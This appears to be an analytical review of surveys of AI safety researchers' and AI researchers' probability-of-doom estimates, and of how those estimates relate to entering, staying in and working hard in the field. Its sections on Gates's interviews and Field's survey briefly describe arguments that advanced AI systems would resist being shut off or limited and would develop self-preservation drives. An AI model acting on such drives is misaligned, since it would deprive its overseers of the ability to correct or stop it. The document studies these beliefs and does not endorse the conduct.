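# Doom estimates, motivation and career intentions among AI safety researchers: the survey evidence

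## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer

AI safety research aims mainly to reduce the risks of AI systems rather than to make them more capable. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) gave roughly this definition to the AI researchers they surveyed for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Their examples included making machine-learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, policy research, and the study of long-term existential risks. The field is small, and part of its workforce comes from the effective altruism (EA) community, a loose international movement of people who use evidence and argument to try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good.

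People in and around the field often summarize their view of the danger as p(doom), the probability they give that advanced AI leads to human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. A doom estimate is the p(doom) a person gives in a survey. Timelines are separate beliefs about when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a human can) will arrive. Two people may both put p(doom) at 20% while one expects AGI in three years and the other in thirty.

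It is not obvious whether people's doom estimates are related to their career choices, or in which direction, partly because the estimates are hard to interpret.

### One label, several questions

In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 researchers who had published at leading AI venues how likely it was that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A separate group of 661 answered a narrower question about how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI systems would cause such an outcome. Their median answer was 10% and their mean was 19.4%.

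Every catastrophe that fits the narrow wording also fits the broad one, so the narrow event cannot be more probable, yet respondents gave it higher estimates. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the gap between the means is about 2.7 standard errors on the published figures, and the same two wordings produced the same two medians in 2022. Presumably, naming a mechanism makes the event easier to picture. Adding a date had much less effect. The 655 people who answered the broad question for only the next 100 years again gave a median of 5%. Their mean was lower, at 14.4%, but the difference could plausibly be noise.

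The conditions attached to a question also matter. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) reused the broad question with an audience at Harvard, but told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Anyone who expects governments to step in has to set that expectation aside, which should usually raise their estimate. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median beforehand was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the AI researchers' median. Nobody can tell how much of that difference is due to the added condition, because the audience had also chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, picked from seven ranges rather than typing a number, and answered more than two years after the researchers.

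The event can also be defined broadly. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) counted a future as a catastrophe even if humanity survives, provided it uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. A reader asked whether that covered a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented if someone had built one. The authors replied that they had meant to include such cases but that respondents might not have read the definition that way.

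Public estimates differ in their time horizons and in the conditions attached to them. Klainerman (2026), *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, includes three examples. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, gave more than 10% for extinction within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50%, with no date in the statement cited. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

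Williams is not necessarily the most worried of the three, because Williams's estimate assumes no slowdown. Someone who gave 70% without a slowdown and 5% with one, and who thought a slowdown 80% likely, would have an overall estimate of 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 5% = 18%, well below Irving's.

For a study of careers, this sensitivity to wording is a bigger problem when comparing surveys than when comparing people within one survey. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of those 1,321 researchers' answers to the broad question ran from 0% to 70%. People who read the same words differed by far more than the few points that a change of wording moved the median. A single survey could therefore show a link between doom estimates and careers, even if the level of the estimates deserves little trust. The level may deserve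 very little, since Grace and colleagues point to a related study in which college graduates gave answers nearly six orders of magnitude apart depending on how the question about AI risk was asked.

### Three outcomes, and two beliefs about the risk

The career question covers entry, effort and retention. Entry means starting paid or near full-time work on AI safety. Effort is how much and how effectively a person works once in the field, and nearly all the evidence on it is self-reported. Retention means still working on AI safety at a later date, for any employer. A career intention is what someone says they plan to do, and it is weaker evidence than any of these outcomes because plans fall through and jobs are scarce.

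The same belief could affect these outcomes in opposite ways. Fear might lead a person to enter the field at 24 and exhaust them by 30. A study that measured only entry would find that fear draws people into the field but miss the later exhaustion.

Beliefs about the size of the risk also need to be separated from perceived tractability, which is how far a person thinks safety work can lower that risk. AI researchers seem to distinguish the two. In the 2023 survey, 54% called the alignment problem (getting advanced AI to do what people want rather than what they literally asked for) very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. On the whole, though, respondents did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

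A doom estimate also partly reflects how much the respondent expects safety work to reduce the risk. Suppose one person thinks the risk would be 40% if nobody did safety work and 10% given the work she expects to happen, while another thinks it is 10% either way. Both would give 10% as their all-things-considered estimate, and most survey questions would not reveal that they disagree about whether the work is worth doing.

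Two cases from September 2026 show that people with similar worries about AI can make different career choices. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports his claim that AI's own builders sincerely think it might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Hubinger publicly agreed but stayed at Anthropic. In his fuller statement, reported in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, he admitted that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

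Two people are too few to establish a general link, and Coxon is an imperfect example because he worked on pretraining, the first large stage of building a language model, rather than safety research before he left Anthropic. Still, people who are similarly alarmed can evidently make either decision.

### Five hypotheses

The simplest view is that high doom estimates motivate people to do AI safety research. If a person sincerely thinks there is an even chance that everyone dies, most other careers look trivial compared with trying to prevent it. On this view, people with higher estimates should be more likely to enter the field, work hard and stay. But alarm alone does not determine what someone will do, and a frightened person may equally well become a campaigner or avoid the subject.

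High estimates might instead demoralise people. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 95% may decide that the work is hopeless and the remaining years are better spent with family, or may keep working with less effort. Effort and retention should then fall as estimates rise. Entry into the field should fall too, although there is little data on people who despair before they apply. One objection is that people do work hard for causes they expect to lose, especially alongside others.

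Motivation could rise with doom estimates at the low end of the range and fall at the high end, with a peak in the middle. A researcher who puts the chance of doom at 1% may see it as a problem for others to work on, and one who puts it at 99% may think nobody can solve it. At 40%, the problem may look both serious and solvable.

This possibility is easy to miss because researchers usually summarise a link with a correlation (r), a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two things move together in a straight line. If doom estimates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and motivation peaked at 50% and fell equally on either side, r would be zero despite a strong relationship. If nearly everyone in the sample gave an estimate below 50%, the same curve would produce a positive r, which would look like evidence for the simple motivation story.

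A fourth view is that people are motivated only by the belief that their work will help, so doom estimates predict careers only to the extent that they correlate with that belief. If so, people who agree on how much safety work can achieve should behave alike whether they put the chance of doom at 10% or 80%. Testing this requires asking the same respondents how likely they think doom is and how much they think safety work can achieve.

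Finally, working in AI safety may change people's doom estimates, rather than the estimates leading people into the work. New recruits regularly read the arguments, take on their colleagues' views, and have a motive to regard the problem as serious because they have committed their careers to it. Their estimates may also fall if recruits find the worst scenarios less inevitable as they become familiar with them, or begin to expect their own work to succeed. If this is the only reason insiders' and outsiders' estimates differ, estimates taken before people enter the field should not predict who enters.

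This last hypothesis requires that estimates can change, and there is some evidence that they do. At Harvard, 35 of the 89 matched respondents changed their estimates after an hour of talk, conversation and questions, 29 of them upwards, and the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and Kestin and Soares note that respondents may have felt pressure to report more worry afterwards.

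Estimates may fall after people enter the field. Of the 75 researchers who answered a survey by Clarke and his co-authors, 69% said that since their first year in AI safety or governance they had lowered their probability for one well-known scenario, in which a single superintelligent system takes control. These answers rely on memory and concern one scenario rather than p(doom) as a whole. Clarke and his co-authors add that respondents may have come to think other disasters would happen first. Still, the result suggests that an estimate collected in someone's fifth year in the field is a poor substitute for the one they arrived with.

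These hypotheses can all be true. High estimates might lead people to join the field and later lead some of them to leave, while working in it moves everyone's estimate closer to the average among their colleagues.

### An illustrative model of the reasons to join

A toy calculation, which uses no survey data, helps show why the direction is hard to guess without evidence. Let p be the probability of doom and S be how much better it is to avoid the catastrophe than to suffer it. The value of joining the field is then S times the fall in p that one's own work causes. Whether a higher p makes joining more or less valuable depends on how that fall varies with p.

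A career's work might reduce the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, whatever the starting level. As long as there is that much risk to remove, p then doesn't affect the reason to join, and someone at 5% has as much reason as someone at 95%.

Another possibility is that work shifts the odds. The odds of doom are p/(1-p), so a probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1 and 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The log-odds, written L, are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Suppose a person's work lowers L by a small fixed amount k. Turning log-odds back into a probability gives p = 1/(1 + e^(-L)), and the slope of that curve is p(1-p). So the fall in p is approximately

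k·p·(1-p).

At p = 50% this is 0.25k, and at p = 5% or 95% it is 0.05 × 0.95 × k = 0.0475k. Someone at 50% therefore has about five times as much reason to join as someone at 5% or 95%. Similarly, a single vote is most likely to matter in a close race.

Two more assumptions are at least as easy to defend. The first is that doom requires several safeguards to fail in turn. If a researcher's work makes one of those failures 1% less likely, the risk of doom also falls by 1% of its current value, so it falls by the most percentage points for people with high estimates. The second is that survival requires several things to go right. If the work makes one of them 1% more likely, the chance of survival rises by 1% of its current value, so the risk of doom falls by the most percentage points for people with low estimates.

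| How the work acts | Fall in p | Start at 5% | Start at 50% | Start at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a fixed 0.25 points | constant | 0.25 points | 0.25 points | 0.25 points |
| Lowers log-odds by k = 0.01 | k·p·(1-p) | 0.0475 points | 0.25 points | 0.0475 points |
| Cuts the risk by 1% of itself | 0.01·p | 0.05 points | 0.50 points | 0.95 points |
| Raises the chance of survival by 1% of itself | 0.01·(1-p) | 0.95 points | 0.50 points | 0.05 points |

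The sizes are arbitrary, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. But together the rows reproduce nearly every pattern the hypotheses describe: flat, peaked, rising and falling. A doom estimate gives no particular reason to join or stay away without a belief about how safety work affects the risk, and that belief is perceived tractability. People's k probably also varies with their p. Someone whose estimate is 95% often got there by deciding that alignment is extremely hard, which would also make their k small.

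The model describes reasons to work, while the surveys measure how motivated people feel. Hardly anyone motivates themselves by multiplying the stakes by a change in log-odds. Two people who put the chance of doom at 5% and 95% could have equally good reasons to join the field but feel very different levels of motivation. So a survey finding that pessimists report low spirits would not refute the model's arithmetic, and a finding that motivation peaks at 50% would not show that people reason in odds.

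### The data an answer needs

The estimate has to come before the career outcome. A cross-sectional survey collects answers from each person once, so it can show that people in the field have higher estimates than people outside it, but not which led to the other. A panel survey collects answers from the same people repeatedly, so it can show which came first. Even then, the estimate should be recorded before the person decides on a career, because an estimate from someone who has already applied for a safety job may be part of the decision or a justification of it.

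An answer also requires a comparison group of people who could have entered the field and did not. If nine in ten new safety researchers were worried, but so were nine in ten of those who went elsewhere, worry does little to explain who entered. The groups should also be similar in other respects, which is hard to achieve. Someone with five years in the EA community may have a high doom estimate, short timelines and a friend who is hiring, and any of the three could be why they took the job. Recording timelines and perceived tractability alongside the doom estimate would at least let a researcher compare people who differ on one and agree on the others.

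And somebody has to follow up the people who leave. Selection bias is error that arises because the people studied differ systematically from those the conclusion is about, and a survey of current staff is badly exposed to it on the question of retention. If pessimism drives people out, the pessimists still at their desks are the ones it did not drive out, and they may look admirably motivated. (How far this can distort a correlation is a matter for numbers, which come later.)

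Surveys that question the same people more than once easily lose respondents. Kestin and Soares ran what was in effect a very short panel, with everyone in one lecture hall for about an hour, and 40 of the 129 people who filled in the first questionnaire did not fill in the second. A study of retention has to find its respondents again after several years, when some have changed employer or country and some may no longer think the subject is worth answering questions about.

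## Surveys that ask safety researchers for a doom estimate

Two surveys published a week apart in June 2021 asked people working on AI safety for a doom estimate, and the organisers of a conference did the same in February 2026. The estimates varied enormously within each survey.

### The 2026 Summit on Existential Security

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit, a small event for leaders in work on existential risk (threats of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential). Before the 2026 meeting, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". They published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote most of the published summary, and the organisers say they checked every claim by hand.

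The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Answers in the twenties were the most common, but nine people (15%) gave 70% or more.

Several respondents had trouble with the word "disempowerment". One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Such a respondent could give a high doom estimate without feeling much dread. Another respondent wondered how much control most people have over their time even today.

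The same person can give very different estimates depending on whether a survey asks about extinction or loss of control. When readers discussed the results, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt's guess that a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time, which implies a roughly 9% chance of extinction from a takeover in that period.

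Attendees also gave the year by which they saw an even chance of AGI, which the organisers defined as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median was 2033. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only -0.25, so a linear relationship with timelines accounts for roughly 6% of the variation in doom estimates. With 59 people, the correlation's 95% confidence interval just reaches zero. The 2100 cut-off probably does little to explain the correlation, because nobody's date for even odds of AGI was later than 2045. Timelines and doom estimates seem to be largely separate beliefs in this group.

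### What the attendees wanted more of

The organisers asked which sub-fields most needed significantly more resources, and let each person choose up to three out of 14. Only 15% of the 58 people who answered chose technical AI safety research, which put it tenth. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and China–US relations were chosen most often. If everyone had picked three options at random, about 21% would have chosen each one, slightly more than chose technical research.

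The question was about extra resources, so someone who thinks technical research is vital but already fairly well funded would leave it out. The answers therefore don't necessarily show a loss of faith in technical work among people who take the risk seriously. Attendees' memos also broadly agreed that the field is shorter of talent than of money, which is not a reason to avoid working in it.

Attendees also rated whether several risks should get more or fewer resources, on a scale from -2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, where people use AI to seize lasting power, averaged +0.78, and takeover by misaligned AI averaged -0.14. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer.

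The organisers also had a doom estimate from each of these people, but the published results split this preference only by timelines. A split by doom estimate would have been a small, direct test of whether people who think the risk is larger want more work on it, though wanting a field to grow isn't the same as wanting to work in it. Career studies should still account for timelines, given the result here, because if worried people turned out to favour misalignment work, their shorter timelines might be the reason.

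### Were the attendees too alike?

Readers objected to the description of the attendees as "leaders and key thinkers" in the field. One said the organisers had drawn them from a single cluster of opinion, common around Constellation and Trajan House, shared workplaces in Berkeley and Oxford. This reader guessed that the cluster represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Prominent members of the cluster had also written widely read memos urging more attention to AI-enabled human takeover, and the organisers had put those memos on the reading list, so the strong support for that priority was not very surprising.

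An organiser accepted that the selection was real, and thought it fair for an event about existential risk. The organiser replied that attendees' own votes soon decided which memos appeared first, and that many attendees had probably finished the survey before engaging with the memos. The organiser did not have the full data to confirm this. Another reader listed five groups with distinct views, including academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee thought about half of these groups were decently represented.

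The complaint about the memos matters more for the resource questions than for the doom estimates. The memos were about which risks to prioritise, and people who already know the arguments don't seem to change their doom estimates much. Kestin and Soares report that among the 32 people in the Harvard audience who had already heard or read a great deal about the subject, 75% gave the same answer before and after the event, and the average rise was three percentage points.

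Selection is a bigger problem for the doom estimates. People who think the danger is tiny rarely become leaders in a field devoted to it, and those who do are unlikely to be invited to a summit on existential security. The median of 25% therefore describes people who were already committed, and it is little evidence of what people in general believe when they are choosing a career.

### Two surveys from 2021

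In May 2021 Rob Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI. As he reports in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, 44 of them (about 38%) replied.

Both questions asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", but each specified a different cause. The median answer was 20% for "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" and 30% for "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". Among the respondents who left comments, one answered about 2% to both questions and another answered 98% and 96%.

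*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, appeared a week after Bensinger's results. They had collected answers from 75 of the 135 safety and governance researchers they contacted (56%) in August 2020, nine months before Bensinger collected his. Respondents chose from a list the figure closest to their probability of "an existential catastrophe due to AI (at any point in time)". The median was 10% and the mean 23%. For the next 50 years alone, the median was 5% and the mean 12%. Scott Alexander's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a summary of the unpublished full paper, gives the same medians.

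| Survey | Replies | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Bensinger, research question, May 2021 | 44 | Future drastically worse for lack of technical safety research | 20% | about 30% |
| Bensinger, misalignment question, May 2021 | 44 | Future drastically worse because AI systems do not do what their deployers intended | 30% | about 40% |
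| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, August 2020 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |

The answers to the misalignment question and the August 2020 question are hard to reconcile. The 2020 question defined catastrophe more broadly, including deliberate misuse of AI and wars that AI makes worse as well as systems that go wrong by themselves. It should therefore have received higher estimates, but its median was a third of the median for the misalignment question.

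### Why similar groups gave such different figures

The two surveys' results differ partly because of who replied. Five of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked were at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the 2020 survey. Those five averaged 80% on the misalignment question. Removing them lowers the overall mean from 40% to about 35%, which closes five points of the 17-point gap. Another 17 respondents named no employer and averaged about 45%, and some of them may also have been at MIRI. If they are removed as well, the mean is 28% and the median is 26%. The mix of respondents might therefore explain most of the difference in means, but the medians would still be far apart.

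The wording probably contributed as well. A co-author of the 2020 survey thought that a future "drastically less" valuable sounds likelier than an "existential catastrophe", and that some people may have read the second phrase as extinction despite the definition. It is also unclear how large a loss counts as drastic. Bensinger would have counted losing 10% of what humanity could achieve. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose definition many in the field know, reserves "existential catastrophe" for cases where very little of that potential is left.

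One respondent's estimate in Bensinger's survey depended heavily on how they read the misalignment question. They answered 50%, but they were including futures in which nobody ever builds sufficiently advanced AI, because AI would then have failed to deliver what people wanted. On a narrower reading, their answer was "more like 15%".

The two surveys also collected estimates differently. Bensinger let people write any number, while the 2020 survey offered 33 options, starting at 0.0001%, with fourteen below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger argued that a list like this implies that low answers are normal. Its middle option was 20%, so a respondent with no firm view who chose something near the middle would give a much lower estimate than on an ordinary scale from 0% to 100%, where the midpoint is 50%. Neither survey tried both formats, so their results can't show how much the format affected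 the answers.

Bensinger's questionnaire was also much shorter, which may have attracted busier people, and some of the difference may be chance. People who discussed the discrepancy at the time mostly attributed it to several small effects combined. That seems about right, though it's an unsatisfying explanation for a threefold difference.

### Pressure to give an acceptable number

Some researchers have described wanting to adjust their answers. One respondent to the 2020 survey remembered feeling uneasy about giving their real probabilities, for fear of making the community look a bit weird. They gave them anyway, but found it odd to write 65% for things they assumed "a bunch of reputable EAs" would put at only 10%. In two conversations with people who seemed likely to be put off by high figures, the respondent unintentionally gave unusually low ones and noticed afterward.

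Bensinger thought that pressures like this mainly push public estimates down. Someone who calls a danger unlikely but worth attention sounds like a careful scientist, while someone who calls it likely can sound like a crank. Pessimists may also fear starting a panic or being accused of it.

But researchers can also feel pressure to give higher estimates. Bensinger acknowledged that his respondents knew he thought the risk was high, and that some might have followed an online argument in which he had just criticised a low estimate. He removed respondents' names before publishing the data, so at least some had answered knowing he could see who they were. A reader who worked partly on AI risk also admitted to being biased towards higher estimates because they make one's own work seem more important.

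The same reader doubted that embarrassment explained Bensinger's high figures. If people were hiding high estimates in public, anonymous surveys should reveal them, yet three earlier anonymous surveys had all produced lower figures than Bensinger's. The comparison is loose, since one of the three covered AI researchers in general and another dated from 2008, but it suggests that anonymity alone doesn't reveal many hidden pessimists.

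Researchers may not know what an acceptable number would be. Before releasing the results, Bensinger invited forecasts in *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*. One forecaster expected a median of 10% on the research question but personally believed 20%, which was the actual median. Bensinger's own earlier prediction was too high. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put more than 10% on a claim much like the research question. In his survey, 11 of the 19 safety and strategy researchers from those organisations (58%) did.

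For career research, it matters whether everyone shades their answers in the same way. Suppose everyone reports a figure halfway between their real estimate and 10%, so that someone at 70% reports 40% and someone at 30% reports 20%. The mean falls, but the correlation between doom estimates and any career outcome stays the same, because every answer moves towards 10% in the same proportion. Shading can distort the correlation if it depends on a person's career situation. If job applicants raised their figures to fit in and everyone else answered honestly, a survey would find that applicants were more worried, even if their real beliefs were no different.

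### What the spread implies for entry

These surveys show that there is no single level of worry a person has to reach before joining the field, since people who put the risk at 5% and people who put it at 95% do the same kind of work. Of the 15 technical safety researchers in Bensinger's comparison with his 2017 prediction, five gave 10% or less on the research question. Social pressure and differences in wording could explain all of this spread only if their effects were extraordinarily large, because people answering the same question in the same survey gave figures close to both ends of the scale.

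People can think extinction unlikely and still find the risk worth working on. With about 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths.

Nine of the 59 Summit respondents gave 70% or more, and the five at MIRI averaged 80% on the misalignment question, yet all of them were still involved in the field. Evidently not everyone with a very high estimate leaves, though anyone who had left because of one would not have been at the Summit.

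The level of worry may still affect who enters the field. Nobody at the Summit gave an estimate below 5%, while half of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave 5% or less. People with very low estimates may seldom join, or they may raise their estimates after joining.

The cluster of answers in the twenties can't show whether motivation peaks in the middle unless we also know how many people outside the field hold each view. Suppose that, among people who could join, 1,000 put the risk near 5%, 100 put it near 25% and 20 put it near 90%, and that 10, 20 and 4 of them join, respectively. The recruits' answers would cluster around 25%, much as they did at the Summit. But the rate of joining would be 1% in the least worried group and 20% in both of the others, so it would not peak in the middle.

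### Hints about tractability

The two older surveys contain some evidence about perceived tractability, although neither was designed to measure it. The 2020 survey asked respondents to imagine that people aligned with the effective altruism, longtermist or rationalist movements put no further money or work into AI safety and governance. The mean estimated probability of catastrophe was 32% in that scenario, compared with 23% in the real world. If the same people answered both questions, respondents on average expected these movements' future work to reduce the risk by nine percentage points, or a little over a quarter.

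The medians were 25% and 10%, which makes the effect look larger. But the nine-point difference is easier to interpret, because a difference between two medians need not be the typical person's difference. It also describes what a whole community might achieve, whereas a person choosing a job wants to know what one more recruit would add. Even so, this question comes closer than a bare doom estimate to the belief that ought to matter for careers. If each person's pair of answers were released, readers could check whether the most worried respondents also expected the work to achieve the most.

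Bensinger's research question has a similar use. He meant respondents to compare the actual future with one in which humanity made a huge effort on technical safety before AGI arrived, such as ten thousand top researchers working for the equivalent of 200 years. The answer is roughly the chance that an effort on that scale would make the decisive difference. Two respondents gave 50% to the misalignment question, but one gave 50% to the research question and the other gave 20%, explaining that work on how AI is deployed seemed really important and did not count as technical research. A third gave 90% to the misalignment question and only 20% to the research question, explaining that technical research was necessary but far from sufficient.

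Safety researchers who look similar in a survey that asks only for p(doom) might still give a student quite different advice about whether to become a technical researcher or go into policy. Treating "AI safety" as one career is therefore risky when looking for a link with doom estimates.

### No measure of motivation or career plans

None of the three surveys published anything about how motivated respondents were, how hard they worked or what they planned to do next. Bensinger noticed in passing, though, that respondents with high estimates had left many more substantive comments, but he didn't know why. They may have been keener, or people with unusual views may have felt more need to explain themselves.

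No survey of safety staff from 2025 or 2026 seems to have published results on both a doom estimate and motivation or career plans. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) covers AI experts in general rather than safety staff, and most of the experts had not heard of some basic safety concepts. MATS, a research fellowship that trains people for AI safety work, surveyed 123 of its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and published figures on their employers, funding and publications, but no doom estimates.

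A fellowship like MATS could collect the missing data with fairly little effort. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and roughly 120 received offers. Asking for p(doom) on the application form would record each estimate before the outcome and include people who later went elsewhere. But applicants would have a reason to give the number they thought the selectors wanted, so the programme would have to keep the answers from anyone involved in selection and convince applicants that it would.

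## AI researchers outside the field: does concern go with interest in safety work?

Everyone who answered the Summit and 2021 surveys already worked on AI risk, so neither survey had a comparison group. AI researchers in general are a natural one, because many have the technical skills that safety organisations want and most don't work on safety. If those who worry about AI risk are no more interested in safety work than the rest, worry alone probably doesn't bring people into the field.

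AI researchers outside the field are an imperfect comparison group because most have probably never considered a safety job. The most informative comparison would be with people who considered one and turned it down.

### Interviews with 97 researchers

In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Vael Gates (2022) looked for traits and beliefs associated with interest in alignment work. The data came from 40- to 60-minute interviews with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through informal recommendations. Unlike the Harvard audience, these researchers had not chosen to attend a talk about AI risk.

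Gates asked when AGI might arrive and then presented two arguments. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off or limiting them. Gates counted researchers as sympathetic only if they found both arguments valid. Someone can accept both and still think that testing and oversight will almost certainly prevent a catastrophe, so this measure is not a doom estimate.

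Gates also asked some of the researchers whether they would work on alignment, though the wording varied. Three were already doing so, 13 were interested in long-term safety but had reservations, and 35 said no. Almost all of the 13 said they would need more knowledge, a specific research question or some incentive.

Researchers who were more sympathetic to the arguments were not clearly more interested in the work. Gates had expected sympathy and interest to measure much the same thing, but concluded that they didn't. People who expected AGI sooner were more interested in alignment work, and academics were somewhat more interested than people in industry. Researchers were generally concerned only if they believed AGI would happen at all.

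Researchers who rejected the arguments had a lower average h-index, a measure that combines how much someone has published with how often others cite it. People at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept the arguments. But h-index was unrelated to whether someone wanted to work on alignment. Gates checked many pairs of variables without correcting for the number of checks, so some of the weaker links are probably due to chance.

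The weak link between sympathy and interest may partly reflect whom Gates asked about working on alignment. Gates asked only 55 people this question and tended not to ask those who rejected the arguments or thought AGI would never happen, to avoid frustrating them. Most of those people would presumably have said no.

Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of the 55 accepted both arguments and 15 sceptics did not, and that 12 of the 40 and 4 of the 15 were interested in safety work. The rates of interest would be nearly equal, at 30% and 27%. If the 42 people Gates didn't ask were all sceptics who would have said no, the rate among all sceptics would be 4 in 57, or 7%. Gates thinks asking everyone would have strengthened the link between concern and interest, but only a little.

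The reasons people gave for declining suggest another explanation. Some had other priorities, interests or skills, and some wanted to see examples of the risks in current systems. Others felt too far from the forefront of the relevant research to be a good fit. Many assumed that companies, governments or society would deal with the problem.

Gates suspected that interviewees thought they were being asked whether they were free to take on an alignment project close to their existing research. A computer-vision specialist might accept every argument and still decline because nothing in alignment resembled their work. That reason is closer to perceived tractability than to the size of the risk, though it concerns what one person could contribute rather than what the whole field could.

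### Changed beliefs and changed work

Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take new action in their work.

Those 12 can't be counted as entrants to the field, because a new action could be as small as raising the subject with a colleague, and the question did not ask whether anyone had changed jobs. The question about beliefs is also hard to interpret, because it did not ask in which direction they had changed. Respondents were answering the person who had interviewed them, which may have encouraged some to say yes out of politeness. Gates had no comparison group of researchers interviewed about something else, so we don't know how many would have changed their views over those months anyway.

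None of the 12 had said in the interview that they were interested in alignment work. It's tempting to conclude that stated interest is worthless as a predictor, but the numbers are too small for that. Suppose all 13 interested researchers replied to the follow-up, and that new actions had nothing to do with interest. The chance that 12 people drawn at random from the 82 would include none of the 13 is

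69/82 × 68/81 × … × 58/71 ≈ 0.11,

so it would happen about one time in nine. The three researchers already working on alignment also had little reason to do anything new after hearing familiar arguments.

Neither timelines nor sympathy with the arguments predicted who would report a lasting effect or a new action. The best predictor of a lasting effect was whether people said during the interview that they had changed their minds about anything (a correlation of 0.49, among 50 people). But those who said so were hardly more likely than others to express interest in alignment work (a correlation of 0.04). It seems that a good conversation about risk can affect what researchers believe without making them more interested in changing jobs.

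### Familiarity and concern in Field's survey

Severin Field's survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* measured how well people knew the ideas behind concern about existential risk from AI. Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly authors of NeurIPS papers, and 111 took part. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements and their familiarity with technical terms from machine learning and AI safety.

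Some beliefs tended to go together. The "AI as a controllable tool" cluster included the beliefs that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The "AI as an uncontrollable agent" cluster included the beliefs that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field concluded that experts hold two distinct worldviews. But the evidence consists of correlations between experts' answers, and these correlations would also appear if experts were spread evenly between the two outlooks, with many near the middle.

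The most quoted result is that 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (the detailed results give 77%). But 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. If the same people rated both statements, at least 77 + 43 − 100 = 20% agreed with both. Agreeing that researchers should be concerned is evidently a weak commitment, and it doesn't show whether the respondent would do any safety work.

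One of the terms was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Gates's second argument was a version of it. According to the abstract, 21% of experts "had heard of" the term, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the remaining 16% or so knew a little about it.

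About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that self-preservation and control drives would emerge in sufficiently advanced systems, but far fewer knew the term for this idea well. The familiarity questions therefore partly measure whether respondents have read the safety literature, rather than whether they have thought about the problem.

Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was -0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The contrast was sharper for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Of those who knew this term well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always just turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

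Much of the -0.23 could come from the safety researchers in the sample, who knew the terms and were also very worried. Suppose a small group makes up a share q of a sample and differs from everyone else by d₁ standard deviations on one measure and d₂ on another. (A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average.) The gap between the groups then contributes

q(1 − q) × d₁ × d₂

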